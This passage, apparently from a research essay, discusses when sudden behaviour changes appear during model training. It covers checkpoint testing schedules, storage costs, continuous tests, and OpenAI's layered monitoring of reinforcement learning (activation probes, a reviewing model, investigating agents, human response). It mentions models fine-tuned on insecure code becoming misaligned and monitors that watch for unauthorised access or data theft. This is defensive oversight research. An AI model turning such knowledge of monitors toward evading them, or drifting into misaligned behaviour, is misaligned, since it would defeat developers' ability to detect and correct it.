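The bound assumes a constant switching rate, and it can be badly wrong if the network is drifting towards the switch. The transformers that learned addition modulo 97 in the main setting of the delay law generalised at around step 3,000. If a hundred such runs had been stopped at step 1,500, none would have switched, and the formula would give each a chance of no more than 6 per cent of switching in the next 3,000 steps. In fact, nearly all of them would have switched. The absence of switches so far is informative about the future only if further training does not itself bring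 the switch closer. A developer can check this by branching runs from an early and a late checkpoint and comparing how soon they switch.

The record also loses its value when the settings change. Escape rates depend steeply on the noise, so a long period without sudden changes at a low learning rate is little help in predicting the first thousand steps after a developer raises the learning rate again.

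### What to measure during a run

Testing is best done most often just after the data or learning rate changes. Of the models fine-tuned on insecure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 began to change after step 8, and in Dong's small Pythia model the induction circuit formed about 500 steps after the repeated passages were added at the start of training. Testing at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on after each change of data or learning rate covers the first 1,024 steps with eleven tests, and dates any change in the model to within a factor of two. Later tests can be further apart, as long as the gap is no longer than the delay a developer can tolerate.

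Storing the checkpoints need not be a problem. With four-byte numbers, the parameters of a seven-billion-parameter model and the two running averages that Adam keeps take up 84 gigabytes. A developer could save a checkpoint every 100 steps and delete it 5,000 steps later unless a test had found something. The stored checkpoints would take up about 4 terabytes at any moment.

The tests should return continuous values, such as the log-probability of a particular bad answer. Where researchers know the mechanism, they can track its parts, such as the previous-token head that precedes induction. The norm, the spectral entropy and the peak in the gradient norm are easier to record, but they need calibration on runs where the behaviour has already changed. For behaviour that appears in a model's answers, sampling many answers early in training gives the most direct estimate of how often it occurs.

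A developer can also train a probe, a small classifier that detects a named behaviour from the network's internal activity. OpenAI uses such classifiers during reinforcement learning. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), they run on every token the model samples and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which look for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computation as the inference it monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes the same approach as a series of layers, starting with activation probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent and then a human response.

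This system detects misconduct once it has begun, but it does not estimate when a model will begin to misbehave. A probe for one behaviour may also miss another. In August, OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested models at a smaller scale to get evidence in advance.

Small runs are most informative when there are several of them. Ten copies with different seeds show whether the switching times cluster, in which case a developer can forecast a date, or scatter, in which case the forecast should be a rate. If each copy uses a hundredth of the main run's compute, even the 59 quiet runs in the table use less than two thirds of it. The main weakness is that timing in small models may not hold for larger ones. Larger Pythia models learned to copy earlier, and only some of the models trained on insecure code became measurably misaligned,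 so a developer needs small runs at several sizes to see whether the change comes earlier or later as size increases.

If the switch is an escape, a developer may be able to change its rate without being able to predict when it will happen. Ersoy and Wiesner suggest adjusting the ratio of batch size to learning rate to speed up or suppress the switch. A larger batch would then be an easy precaution against an unwanted escape. It would do little against a drift, and in Aoyama and colleagues' runs larger batches made the induction circuit form earlier. Ersoy and Wiesner also predict that deeper networks have higher barriers, and that a task with several features should produce up to one delayed jump per feature.

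If a switch happens, the developer can return to a checkpoint from well before it and continue with the data in a different order. That may be enough to avoid another escape, but to prevent a drift, the developer also has to change the data or the settings.
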